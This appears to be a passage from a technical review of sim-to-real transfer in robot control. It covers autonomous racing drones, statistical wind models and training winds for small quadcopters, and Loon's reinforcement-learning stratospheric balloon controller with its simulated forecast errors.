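To test whether the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives in simulation: a policy trained on an idealized drone, one trained the same way but with randomization, and a planned trajectory. All four completed the track under ideal conditions. With more accurate aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, only Swift completed even one lap. The alternatives improved when they were also given the model of perception errors, but none finished reliably. The randomized policy's failure seems to conflict with the results of Song and colleagues, whose randomized policy also trained on a simple model but succeeded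 every time in an accurate simulator. The two experiments used different drones and tracks, and probably different calibration, so neither shows how much randomization can achieve by itself.

Swift then raced against three human champions on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates, using drones of the same weight, shape and power:

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
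| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift had the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. The policy received no information about the other drone, so Swift could not avoid its opponent or slow down when it had a safe lead. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, which human pilots often manage to do. Its perception could also fail if the lighting differed from the lighting in training.

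### Races outside the laboratory

Swift's designers could collect data on the race track with motion capture, which competitions usually rule out. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* reports on a commentary by Guido de Croon, who later helped to develop MonoRace. He wrote that to beat people in any environment, a drone would also have to cope with wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones.

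MonoRace met some of these conditions in April 2025, at a competition in Abu Dhabi. The organizers supplied the drones, designed the indoor track and banned external positioning. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera. In a knockout tournament, MonoRace beat three human world champions, although neither drone finished the final. Its fastest time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, and its top speed was about 100 km/h.

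Its policy is a small network that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Song and colleagues made the opposite choice. The inner controller that compensates for weak motors can behave unpredictably once the motors reach their limits, and removing it allowed faster flight. Without it, the policy had to handle motor errors itself, so Bahnam and colleagues randomized every parameter of the drone model, most of them by 40% or 50%.

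The researchers trained several policies for the event, and the settings show how much slower a drone flies when it keeps thrust in reserve. For the most cautious policy, which took about 23 seconds, they varied the thrust coefficient by 50% and the maximum motor speed by 40%. For the fastest, which took about 16 seconds, they varied both by only 15%. The nominal drone's full thrust is about six times its weight. If the percentages apply in both directions, the weakest drone in the cautious policy's training had a maximum thrust of 1.1 times its weight, barely enough to hover, while the weakest in the fast policy's training had 3.7 times its weight. The researchers also changed the rewards, so the narrower ranges do not account for the whole difference in speed.

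The cautious policy succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. The policy that won the time trial, in about 17 seconds, succeeded in five of seven flights. In simulation, all the policies succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulator predicted lap times well, but it did not predict crashes well because it did not model errors in the position estimated from the camera.

Some of those errors appeared only when the drone flew hard, so slow test flights would probably have missed them. Sharp turns combined with vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, and its false readings corrupted the position estimate. This caused both crashes of the 17-second policy. The researchers then replaced the accelerometer reading with the acceleration predicted by the drone model whenever the two differed greatly. The policy completed two of four flights before this change and all three after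 it. High thrust also bent the camera cable against other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights and contributed to two crashes.

Bahnam and colleagues suggest training perception and control together, because their control network treats the estimated position as exact. *SkyDreamer* (2025) does this on the same model of drone, with a policy that works directly from camera data and transfers to real flight.

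At the next championship in Abu Dhabi, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). According to the news agency Bernama, the autonomous drone lost the deciding race after it hit a gate and could not recover. TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.03 seconds, ahead of 12.83 seconds for the team behind MonoRace. An article from October 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026), covers MonoRace's victory, which had taken place 18 months earlier.

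## Small drones in wind: which statistics of the wind matter

Swift and MonoRace raced indoors, in air that hardly moved. Outdoors, wind pushes on a drone for the whole flight, and a simulator can reproduce the wind's statistics but not the individual gusts. Some of these statistics can be simulated with a few lines of code, while others take hours of computing, so engineers need to know which ones affect how well a policy flies.

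### The standard wind models

The simplest model is a constant wind, with a speed and direction that the simulator picks at random at the start of each run. A drone can hold its position in a constant wind by leaning at a fixed angle.

A 1-cosine gust is a single smooth pulse of wind:

w(s) = (w_max / 2) × (1 − cos(2πs/d)), for s from 0 to d

where w_max is the peak speed, d is the length of the gust and s is how far the aircraft has moved into it. An 8 m/s wind carries a 20-metre gust past a hovering drone in 2.5 seconds. According to Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, European certification rules for aircraft pair this pulse with a model of continuous turbulence.

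Continuous turbulence is a random fluctuation around the mean wind. Engineers usually take it from the Dryden model or the von Kármán model. Both assume a Gaussian distribution and statistics that stay fixed, but they have different spectra. A spectrum describes how much of the variance lies at each frequency. For the component along the wind, *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) gives the Dryden spectrum as

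Φ(ω) = (2σ²L / πV) × 1 / (1 + (Lω/V)²)

where ω is the frequency, σ the standard deviation of the fluctuation, V the speed of the air past the drone and L a length scale, roughly the size of the larger gusts. The same paper lists formulas for σ and L near the ground. At a height of 10 metres in an 8 m/s wind, they give a σ of about 1.5 m/s and an L of about 67 metres, so a typical gust takes about eight seconds to pass.

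A program can produce such wind by filtering a stream of independent random numbers. In Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, an open-source drone simulator, the rule is

next fluctuation = α × present fluctuation + σ√(1 − α²) × new random number

with α = e^(−VΔt/L), where Δt is the time step. The ratio L/V is the correlation time, over which the fluctuation loses most of its memory. If it is 2 seconds and the time step is 0.02 seconds, α is 0.99, so each step keeps 99% of the previous fluctuation.

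The von Kármán model has more fast gusts than the Dryden model. At high frequencies, a tenfold increase in frequency cuts the Dryden spectrum by a factor of 100 but the von Kármán spectrum by only about 46. *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (2019) reports that the von Kármán model matches measured turbulence better and is the preferred model in the US military specification. The Dryden model remains popular because a simple filter reproduces it exactly.

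Training often combines several wind models. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a small airplane in a steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s plus Dryden gusts (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*). They set the gust strength for a wind of 30 knots (about 15 m/s), so the simulated air was rougher than the Dryden model would normally make it at 3 to 7 m/s. They tested the policy only in simulation.

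### How long a gust lasts

Lasting gusts carry a drone farther than independent fluctuations with the same standard deviation, because independent fluctuations mostly cancel. Suppose an object drifts freely with the wind along one direction, and the wind's velocity fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the simulator draws a new, independent fluctuation every 0.02 seconds, each one moves the object by about 2 cm. Over 60 seconds, the 3,000 moves produce a typical displacement of 0.02 × √3000, or about 1.1 metres.

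Now keep the same spread but give the fluctuations a correlation time τ of 2 seconds. After a time T, the variance of the displacement is

2σ²τ × (T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)))

which is 232 square metres for T = 60 seconds, so the typical displacement is about 15 metres. A histogram of the wind speeds would be the same in both cases.

A drone corrects its position, which limits the drift but does not remove the difference. If a controller removes deviations with a time constant of half a second, the typical error is about 7 cm with independent fluctuations and 45 cm with correlated ones. A policy trained with independent noise therefore has a much easier task than the real wind would set it, even if the spread is exactly right. (Errors in a wind forecast can last for hours, which makes them a serious problem for high-altitude balloons.)

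### What Gaussian turbulence leaves out

In a Gaussian wind model, a fluctuation of more than four standard deviations in either direction has a probability of about 6 in 100,000. Student's t distribution has heavier tails, and with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, it gives such a fluctuation a probability of about 4 in 1,000. If a new value is drawn every two seconds, the Gaussian model produces one of these gusts about every nine hours and the t distribution produces one about every nine minutes.

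Changes in measured wind speed over a few seconds also have heavy tails. They matter to a drone because it may already be leaning into the present wind when the next gust arrives. *On the statistics of wind gusts* reports that the measured probability of one strong gust was about a million times what a Gaussian with the same standard deviation would give. *Wind Energy and the Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer* (2012) also found that changes over three seconds were non-Gaussian, and notes that the wind-energy industry's standard assumed Gaussian fluctuations.

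Part of the excess can come from changing conditions. *Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments* (2008) found that the standard deviation of wind near the ground grows in proportion to the mean speed, which itself keeps changing. Suppose the fluctuations are always Gaussian, but their standard deviation is 0.6 m/s half the time and 1.28 m/s the other half. The overall standard deviation is still 1 m/s, but the probability of a fluctuation of more than 4 m/s is about 9 in 10,000, roughly 14 times what it would be for a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Domain randomization has a similar effect. If the program draws a new wind strength for every run, the fluctuations over the whole of training are heavy-tailed, even though they are Gaussian within each run.

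Real wind contains organized structures such as vortices, long streaks of faster and slower air, wakes behind buildings and wind turbines, and gust fronts, where the speed jumps as a boundary passes. A Dryden or von Kármán model can have the right variance at every frequency and contain none of these structures, and randomizing the strength of its turbulence does not add them.

### Five training winds compared

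A large-eddy simulation does produce organized eddies. It is a costly flow computation that resolves the larger turbulent eddies and models the small ones. Huang tested whether policies benefit from training in such wind, using a simulated racing drone that had to hover 1 metre above the ground. The policies trained in one of five winds:

- no wind
- 1-cosine gusts of random strength and length
- von Kármán turbulence
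- turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts
- wind from a large-eddy simulation

The large-eddy simulation covered a block of air 200 metres square and 100 metres high, in cells about 0.8 metres across. Huang first recorded five minutes of wind, but the strength of the turbulence differed by up to 40% between the two halves of the recording. A ten-minute recording reduced the difference to about 5% at the heights that mattered, and took about 20 hours to compute on 16 processor threads. The average wind speed in the longer recording was within 3.3% of the intended profile at every height.

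For each wind, Huang trained five policies from different random starting points, for a million steps each. The policies set the speeds of the four motors directly and received no measurement of the wind. Huang then tested every policy in all five winds. Including two classical controllers and a range of wind speeds up to 12 m/s, the tests came to 7,290 simulated flights. These are the crash rates in the main comparison, with 50 flights in each cell and a mean wind of 8 m/s in the windy tests:

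| Training wind | No wind | Gusts | Von Kármán | Added vortices | Large-eddy | Crashes in all 250 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 18 |
| Gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| Von Kármán | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 22 |
| Added vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Large-eddy | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

The average position error was between 0.29 and 0.33 metres for every combination of training and test wind. Policies did no better in the kind of wind they had trained in than in other kinds, and even those trained without wind usually stayed in the air.

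The policies trained with vortices crashed slightly less often than those trained with gusts, although Huang writes that gust training ranked first in every test. A difference of two crashes in 250 flights means little, but the results do support the practical conclusion that 20 hours of flow computation gave no measurable advantage over a one-line formula for a gust.

The high crash rate after von Kármán training is harder to interpret. These policies also crashed in 8% of flights without wind, so the wind was probably not the main cause. With only five policies per training wind, a single badly trained one could account for all 22 crashes.

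The position errors were also about the same with and without wind. A geometric controller, the kind of fixed formula that Kunapuli and colleagues compared with learned policies, had errors of only 0.14 to 0.16 metres in the windy tests and never crashed. The learned policies' larger errors therefore came mostly from the policies, and a test in which wind has so little effect on performance cannot reveal much about which wind is best for training. (The other classical controller crashed in every windy test, but Huang had kept settings meant for a drone one-thirtieth of the weight.)

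### Wind compared with spare thrust

Huang explains the small differences by comparing the acceleration the wind causes with the acceleration the motors can produce. An 8 m/s wind accelerates the 0.83 kg racing drone at about 0.5 m/s². The drone's maximum thrust is 4.17 times its weight, so it can accelerate sideways at about 40 m/s² without losing height. Holding its position against the wind takes about 1% of that sideways acceleration and a lean of 3 degrees. None of the learned policies reached maximum thrust in any of their 6,750 test flights.

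The same wind, however, accelerates a 27-gram drone at about 8 m/s², or 40% of the sideways acceleration available from a thrust of 2.25 times its weight. It has to lean about 39 degrees to stay in place, and Huang counted any tilt beyond 60 degrees as a crash. The drone's top speed is 8.3 m/s, so hovering in this wind is almost like flying at full speed.

Huang repeated the experiment with this drone in another 5,040 simulated flights. In 8 m/s von Kármán turbulence, policies trained without wind had the lowest crash rate (36%) and those trained with vortices had the highest (58%), although Huang writes that gust training came first here too. This is weak evidence that training in realistic wind does harm, because it comes from only one test and compares the best of five results with the worst. It does show that the choice of training wind can make a larger difference on a drone with little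 thrust to spare.

Spare thrust is not the whole explanation, because the geometric controller crashed in only 0% to 10% of flights on the same 27-gram drone, with the same motors, at the same wind speed. At 12 m/s, which is beyond the drone's top speed, every controller failed.

Huang recommends that engineers measure motors and sensors before turbulence. Tayal similarly thinks motor lag and command delay are usually the largest effects missing from simulations of small quadcopters. This fits the hardware results from racing drones, but Huang's evidence comes entirely from simulated hovering. A drone flying fast between obstacles has less thrust and less room to spare.

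Huang's simulator also applies the wind force only at the drone's center of mass, so its gusts can push the drone but not rotate it. A real gust can strike one rotor before another and tip the drone over, and small eddies can do this more easily than large ones. The simulator therefore leaves out one of the main ways organized eddies might matter. The large-eddy simulation could not have supplied the smallest eddies anyway, because its cells are several times wider than the drone.

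### Steady and varying wind in a tunnel

The wind's variation over time mattered more in tests in real air. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues flew a 2.6-kg drone in front of a wall of 1,296 individually controlled fans. The drone's maximum thrust was 2.2 times its weight, a ratio close to that of Huang's small drone.

Neural-Fly learned from real flights, so its results do not measure a sim-to-real gap, but they do show which properties of wind disturb a real drone. The researchers recorded two minutes of flight in each of six steady winds, up to 6.1 m/s, and trained a neural network to describe the aerodynamic force as

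force = a₁φ₁(state) + a₂φ₂(state) + …

The functions φ depend on how the drone is moving and stay fixed after training, while the controller updates the wind-dependent coefficients a during flight. To keep information about the wind out of φ, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from the φ values and penalized the network that computes φ whenever the prediction was accurate. In a new wind, the controller then has to learn only a few coefficients.

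The drone flew a figure-eight in steady winds and in a wind that rose and fell by 2.4 m/s around a mean of 8.5 m/s. The table compares Neural-Fly with a conventional nonlinear controller and with incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), a method that measures the drone's acceleration, compares it with the desired acceleration and corrects the command by the difference. The numbers are root-mean-square position errors:

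| Controller | Steady, 8.5 m/s | Steady, 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 16.3 cm | 23.9 cm | 31.2 cm |
| INDI | 8.5 cm | 10.7 cm | 11.1 cm |
| Neural-Fly | 5.8 cm | 9.4 cm | 7.6 cm |

The conventional controller did worse in the varying wind than in a steady wind stronger than the varying wind's peak gusts. It corrects for a constant push by slowly accumulating past errors, and the varying wind changed before the correction could catch up. Neural-Fly adapted faster, so it did worse in the stronger steady wind. Which wind statistic matters most therefore depends on how quickly the controller responds.

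The varying wind followed a regular wave that repeated every 6.28 seconds, exactly the time of one lap. Natural gusts are less regular and vary from place to place. O'Connell and colleagues also flew the drone outdoors, with a mean error of 7.5 cm, but only in a gentle breeze of up to about 5 m/s.

### From simulated wind to real fans

Two projects from 2026 trained policies in simulated wind and then flew them in front of real fans. *GustPilot* (Habel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) models the wind as a jet that widens and slows with distance from a fan, and adds occasional bursts and random fluctuations with a correlation time of 0.08 to 0.4 seconds. The policy trained in simulation with one gate near one fan, then flew a real 50-gram drone through up to six gates with up to four fans.

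The policy chooses only the drone's velocity, and a separate controller turns this into motor commands. Habel and colleagues compared two such controllers, INDI and the drone's standard one, in 80 flights. Without wind, the drone completed the course in all 10 flights with INDI and in 9 of 10 with the standard controller. In the three windy courses, it completed 29 of 30 flights with INDI and 6 of 30 with the standard controller. The fans produced airspeeds of up to 3.5 m/s, measured along the flight path.

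The low-level controller therefore made a large difference on a drone about as vulnerable to wind as Huang's smaller one. Habel and colleagues did not fly a policy trained without wind, so we can't tell from their tests how much the simulated jets contributed. The drone also got its position from a motion-capture system, which would not be available outdoors.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, gave the policy an estimate of the wind's push. A drone already has most of the information it needs for this:

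push from the wind = measured acceleration + gravity − thrust / mass

with each term except the mass being a vector, and gravity here counted as positive upward. Sensor noise makes the direct calculation unreliable, so a neural network estimates the push from the last third of a second of flight data. The system subtracts the estimate from the commanded acceleration, to cancel the wind, and also passes it to the policy, which can choose a different route.

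During training, a reward encouraged the policy to keep its distance from obstacles downwind of the drone. The required gap was 0.5 metres plus 0.3 metres for each m/s² of acceleration from the wind, so an acceleration of 3 m/s² required 1.4 metres. In a simulated obstacle course with a 7.5 m/s crosswind, the drone reached its goal in all 20 flights with the wind from one side and all 20 with the wind from the other, choosing different routes for the two wind directions. A policy that only canceled the wind succeeded in 60% of flights in one direction and none in the other.

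A real drone was flown through a cluttered room with fans blowing wind of up to about 7.2 m/s. The full system succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, and the version that only canceled the wind succeeded in 13. If the two were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Two navigation methods without wind estimates succeeded in 10 and 11 flights.

The policy transferred without further training, but Tang and colleagues had to adjust the wind estimator using about ten minutes of real flight. In simulation, the wind was uniform across the room at any given moment, whereas a real fan makes a narrow jet that bends around obstacles. The real flights succeeded, which suggests that an accurate estimate of the wind's force on the drone can make up for some of this error. But the policy cannot use that estimate to prepare for a jet, because the estimate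 only reflects the wind where the drone already is.

### What wind estimates add

*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) used simulation to separate the benefit of knowing the wind from the benefit of a better policy. A network estimated the mean wind from six seconds of flight data, with a typical error of 0.40 m/s, and a policy used the estimate to follow a path through von Kármán turbulence. In level flight, the policy's position error was 48% lower than that of a conventional controller with no wind estimate.

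A learned policy without the wind estimate achieved part of this improvement. The estimate's share was small in light winds. It grew toward half in strong winds when the drone was climbing or descending, but in level flight it peaked at a mean wind of about 8 m/s. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of both policies, because the conventional controller could not correct for a steady push and so always stayed slightly downwind of its target. Training and testing also used the same turbulence model, so it is unclear how well the estimator would work if extreme gusts were more common than in that model.

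Wind estimation works on real aircraft. In *Onboard Wind Estimation for Small UAVs Equipped with Low-Cost Sensors*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a method on a 4-kg flying-wing drone with satellite positioning, motion sensors and an airspeed sensor. The wind is the difference between the aircraft's velocity over the ground and its velocity through the air. The airspeed sensor does not measure the direction of the airflow, so the method estimates it with an aerodynamic model, and errors in that model cause errors in the estimated wind.

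Measurements from aircraft can also improve wind models. Huang cites researchers who fitted a gust model to readings from an airborne laser instrument, and others who used a large airliner's flight data to reconstruct the disturbances it had met. Both groups found departures from stationary Gaussian turbulence. But a large airliner averages out the small gusts that would throw a 27-gram drone off course, so models fitted to its flight data may not represent the wind at a drone's scale well.

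For some tasks, a wind that is the same everywhere would be useless for training. Albatrosses gain energy by repeatedly crossing between slower air near the sea and faster air above it, a technique called dynamic soaring. In *Towards Robust Optimization-Based Autonomous Dynamic Soaring with a Fixed-Wing UAV*, Harms, Lim and colleagues (2025) designed a system that estimates how the wind changes with height and plans a path that still works if the estimate is somewhat wrong. The system plans each path for five versions of the wind at once and maximizes the lowest final speed among them. They tested the wind estimation and path following on a real aircraft in strong wind in Switzerland, but the soaring itself only in simulation.

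## Stratospheric balloons steered through uncertain winds

Unlike a soaring aircraft, a stratospheric balloon has no wings to steer with, so it goes wherever the surrounding air takes it. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew such balloons about 20 km up to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. Its engineers worked with Google researchers to train a balloon controller in simulation by reinforcement learning. The simulator could not reproduce the true wind, so the engineers tried to make its errors resemble those of a weather forecast. On real balloons, the controller did better than the one Loon's engineers had refined by hand for years.

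### Steering by changing altitude

A Loon balloon keeps a nearly constant volume. It pumps in air to become heavier and sink, and releases air to rise. Stratospheric winds form layers that can blow in different directions. The balloon relies on these winds to move horizontally, so if it has drifted too far east, it can look for an altitude where the wind blows west. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) explains that when no layer blows toward the target, a good controller can sometimes still reach it by zigzagging between layers.

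The task is to stay near a fixed point on the ground, called the station. Researchers measure success as time within a radius of 50 km:

TWR50 = time spent within 50 km of the station / total flight time

One percentage point of TWR50 equals 14.4 minutes a day. A steady 10 m/s wind carries a balloon across the full 100 km width of the circle in less than three hours.

The controller repeatedly chooses whether to rise, sink or stay. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that there are around 3^960 possible decision sequences, which corresponds to one choice every three minutes for two days. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, adds that the outcome of each sequence is uncertain because the winds are only partly known. Power is also limited. The pump runs on solar energy by day and batteries at night, so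 a balloon that climbs and sinks too much in the evening may be unable to maneuver before dawn.

In training, the policy earned a reward of 1 for each step within 50 km of the station. The reward fell to 0.4 just outside that circle and decreased further with distance, according to Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023), who reused the formula in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*. The sudden drop gives the policy an incentive to keep the balloon inside the circle, and the gradual decrease lets it earn more by bringing a distant balloon closer. Loon's version also penalized power use.

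### A simulated wind with realistic errors

Loon had about ten years of flight data, but a balloon records the wind only along its own path. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a set of notes on the team's paper in *Nature*, tkukurin (2020) explains that the team therefore could not use these records to determine what would have happened to a balloon that behaved very differently. The team instead used ERA5, a global reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather, made by feeding old observations into a weather model that fills in the wind where there were no observations.

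If the policy had trained on these winds alone, its forecast would always have been correct. It could have learned to plan a route through a distant layer of wind without ever checking that the layer was there. So the simulator used two versions of the wind:

- forecast given to the policy = reanalysis wind
- wind that moves the balloon = reanalysis wind + random noise

The noise represents forecast error. In a Loon patent, *Systems and methods for simulating wind noise models*, Rhodes and Candido (2020) describe how to generate it. Weather data exist only at widely spaced points, and interpolating between them produces wind that is smoother than any real wind. They acknowledge that adding noise may make the simulated wind less accurate at a given place and time, but it makes the wind more realistic, which matters more for testing a controller.

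The noise comes from an algorithm called simplex noise, which produces a smooth random pattern across latitude, longitude, altitude and time. The algorithm computes the value at any point directly from a starting number called the seed, so the program does not have to store the pattern. Because the pattern is smooth, a simulated balloon that returns to an altitude a few minutes later finds nearly the same wind there. A new seed gives an entirely different pattern.

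The patent gives example separations beyond which two noise values are unrelated: 600 km east to west, 400 km north to south, 600 pascals of air pressure, and six hours. At an altitude of 19 km, 600 pascals is a height difference of roughly 600 metres. The pressure range of a balloon that can move between about 15.4 and 19.1 km spans about eight 600-pascal intervals, so the forecast can be wrong in one direction at the bottom of the balloon's range and in another at the top.

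### Why the noise has to be correlated

Persistent wind errors carry a balloon farther than independent ones, just as persistent gusts do a small drone, but the distances are much larger. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 3 m/s in one direction. If the simulator draws a new, independent error every three minutes, the typical displacement after six hours is about 6 km. If the correlation between errors instead falls steadily from one to zero as the time between them increases to six hours, the typical displacement is about 53 km, enough to carry a balloon from the station to beyond the edge of the circle.

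Correlation also determines how useful a balloon's own measurements are. The balloon's drift reveals the true wind at its current altitude, and therefore the forecast error there. If the simulator used independent noise, that error would give no information about the wind 300 metres higher, and the policy would learn to ignore it. If the error were the same at every altitude, a single measurement would correct the entire forecast. Real forecast errors fall between these extremes, so the simulator needs roughly correct correlation distances for the policy to learn how much weight to give a measurement.

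Loon's system does this calculation outside the policy, with a Gaussian process, the kind of model that also represented perception errors for the racing drone Swift. It starts from the forecast and corrects it using the errors measured along the balloon's path. For a single exact measurement, the rule is

correction at another point = c × measured error

remaining standard deviation = σ × √(1 − c²)

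where c is the correlation between the errors at the two points and σ is the standard deviation before the measurement. Suppose σ is 3 m/s and the balloon measures a wind 4 m/s stronger than forecast. At a nearby altitude where c is 0.8, the system raises the forecast by 3.2 m/s, and the remaining uncertainty is 1.8 m/s. At a distant altitude where c is 0.2, it raises the forecast by only 0.8 m/s, and the uncertainty stays at 2.9 m/s.

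The policy receives the corrected wind at each altitude along with its uncertainty, so it can learn when a promising but uncertain layer is worth the power needed to reach it. The best policy for pushing pucks had no explicit estimate of uncertainty and had to work out friction from its memory of earlier pushes. The balloon policy is a network of seven layers with 600 units each. For each action, it predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. According to Candido, it trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

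### How far reanalysis winds are from measured winds

Balloons can also test a reanalysis, because wind speed and direction can be calculated from their satellite-tracked positions. *A comparison of Loon balloon observations and stratospheric reanalysis products* (Friedrich, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) checked four reanalyses against 70 Loon flights from 2014 and early 2015, mostly at southern mid-latitudes. The reanalyses were older than ERA5 and gave winds every six hours, at only three or four levels within the balloons' altitude range.

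The reanalyses were nearly right on average, with a mean wind error below 0.4 m/s in the east-west direction and below 0.1 m/s in the north-south direction. Individual errors were roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 3 m/s. The measured wind tended to oscillate around the reanalysis wind over periods of a day or less, probably because of small atmospheric waves that the reanalyses smooth out. Zero-mean noise with a correlation time of hours is a reasonable model of such errors.

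These errors add up over a flight. When Friedrich and colleagues released simulated balloons in the best of the four reanalyses, the median distance from the real balloon after five days was about 325 km. The mean was about 620 km because a few balloons ended up extremely far away. Those figures exclude periods after a balloon had deliberately changed altitude, and including them raised the median to 574 km. A balloon that keeps changing altitude to stay near one place is probably even harder to predict.

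Reanalysis wind errors are larger near the equator, where Loon later ran its largest test. Friedrich and colleagues describe an earlier comparison with three balloons that flew within 10 degrees of the equator in 2010. The reanalyses had average east-west wind errors of more than 2 m/s, and in some cases errors of about 9 m/s persisted for more than ten days. Large but vertically thin equatorial waves caused these errors, together with a lack of wind measurements over the eastern Pacific and the Indian Ocean.

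An error of 9 m/s amounts to nearly 800 km a day. Noise with the patent's example settings would never produce an error that lasts ten days, so the disturbance statistics would be wrong in this respect. The error may affect a steered balloon less than this distance implies, because the balloon measures the error at its own altitude and the Gaussian process corrects for it, however long it lasts. But in a thin wave, the error can reverse a short distance above or below the balloon, where the correction may no longer hold.

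A real forecast can't use future observations, which adds another source of error, so the 3 m/s spread is probably too low for the errors a balloon faces in operation. Loon also tried to reduce these errors directly. Candido, Singh and Delle Monache trained a network to correct the European centre's stratospheric forecasts, which reduced wind speed errors by 2% to 15% and direction errors by 15% to 25%. The controller still had to handle most of the forecast error.

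### Results in simulation and in flight

The first flight test was over Peru in July 2019. Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller and another nearby with StationSeeker, its existing controller, and measured how close each stayed to a device on the ground. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer throughout the test and followed a smoother path. Candido notes that chance could have decided a single test, so the team ran a longer one.

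That test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific. A newer policy, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours (about 125 balloon-days), while StationSeeker steered others for comparison. Loon chose a place where StationSeeker was already known to work very well. The table shows the flight results reported by tkukurin and the simulated scores that the trade publication AI Business quotes from the *Nature* paper.

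| Measure | StationSeeker | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time within 50 km | 40.5% | 55.1% |
| Pacific flights: time within 50 km | 72% | 79% |
| Pacific flights: power used within 50 km | 33 W | 29 W |
| Pacific flights: power used 50 to 100 km away | 39 W | 55 W |
| Pacific flights: time to return to the circle | 5.0 hours | 3.3 hours |

The learned controller kept the balloon inside the circle for 3.5 hours a day longer than StationSeeker in simulation, and about 1.7 hours a day longer in flight. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the station, overshoot and have to turn back. The learned controller let the balloon drift anywhere inside the circle and used the power this saved to return quickly once it had left.

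The policy scored 24 percentage points higher in reality than in simulation, but this doesn't establish a negative sim-to-real gap, because the two scores come from different winds. According to tkukurin, the simulated test deliberately included a high proportion of difficult conditions, while the flights took place where station-keeping was fairly easy. StationSeeker's score also rose, by more than 31 points. Measuring the gap would require simulating the same 39 days over the same part of the Pacific and comparing the scores.

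The comparison between the controllers is more informative, since each pair of scores comes from similar winds. The learned controller reduced the time spent outside the circle by about a quarter in both settings, from 59.5% to 44.9% in simulation and from 28% to 21% in flight. The close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the policy's advantage did not depend on a peculiarity of the simulated wind.

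The flights tested the system as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the success came from the noise, the Gaussian process or the policy's long time horizon. They also covered only one region and one season. Osprey's *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary published with the paper, points out that layers of opposing wind persist for months only in the equatorial stratosphere. Disturbances arriving from higher latitudes during the test probably helped the balloons too, and the system might do less well elsewhere. Loon did make the learned controller part of its normal operations, and by December 2020 it was in use beyond the test site, steering balloons that provided internet service in Kenya, according to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere*.

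### A public simulator with generated winds

Loon's simulator was proprietary, but in 2022 Greaves and Castro released a public one, the Balloon Learning Environment, along with StationSeeker and Perciatelli44. To avoid distributing huge files of historical wind data, they trained a variational autoencoder on that data. This type of neural network learns to compress each example into a short list of numbers, and can then turn random lists into new examples like the originals. The simulator adds noise to the generated winds, again to represent forecast error.

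Perciatelli44 scores much lower there. Over 10,000 simulated trials of two days each, it stayed within 50 km of the station 31.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% in the team's own simulated tests and 79% over the Pacific. The trials start at random times and places within 10 degrees of the equator, including many where the winds are of little use for steering. A station-keeping score therefore means little without a description of the winds the balloon faced.

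The 31.8% comes from Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, who used the environment to question whether the task needs reinforcement learning at all. Their controller plans during the flight:

1. Take the current forecast, corrected by a Gaussian process, and a model of the balloon.
2. Simulate 100 random plans for the next 12 hours, together with the previous plan and a plan to stay put, and keep the best.
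3. Improve that plan by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every action slightly in the direction that brings the balloon closer to the station.
4. Carry out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then start again.

This planner kept the balloon near its station 39.4% of the time. That is 24% more than Perciatelli44 managed, or an extra 1.8 hours a day. The battery also ran too low less often. The planner needs about 120 times as much computation per step, but each decision takes only 0.13 seconds to compute and lasts three minutes.

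The experiment involved no flights, and the simulator favors the planner in two ways. The planner's model of the balloon is identical to the simulator's, although this probably matters little, because a planner with a much simpler model also beat Perciatelli44. More seriously, Perciatelli44 was trained in Loon's own simulator, so the winds in the public one are unfamiliar to it. A version of the policy with further training reportedly scores between 34% and 38%. Using the higher figure, Pasetsky and colleagues estimate that their best planner leads by only 5% to 10%.

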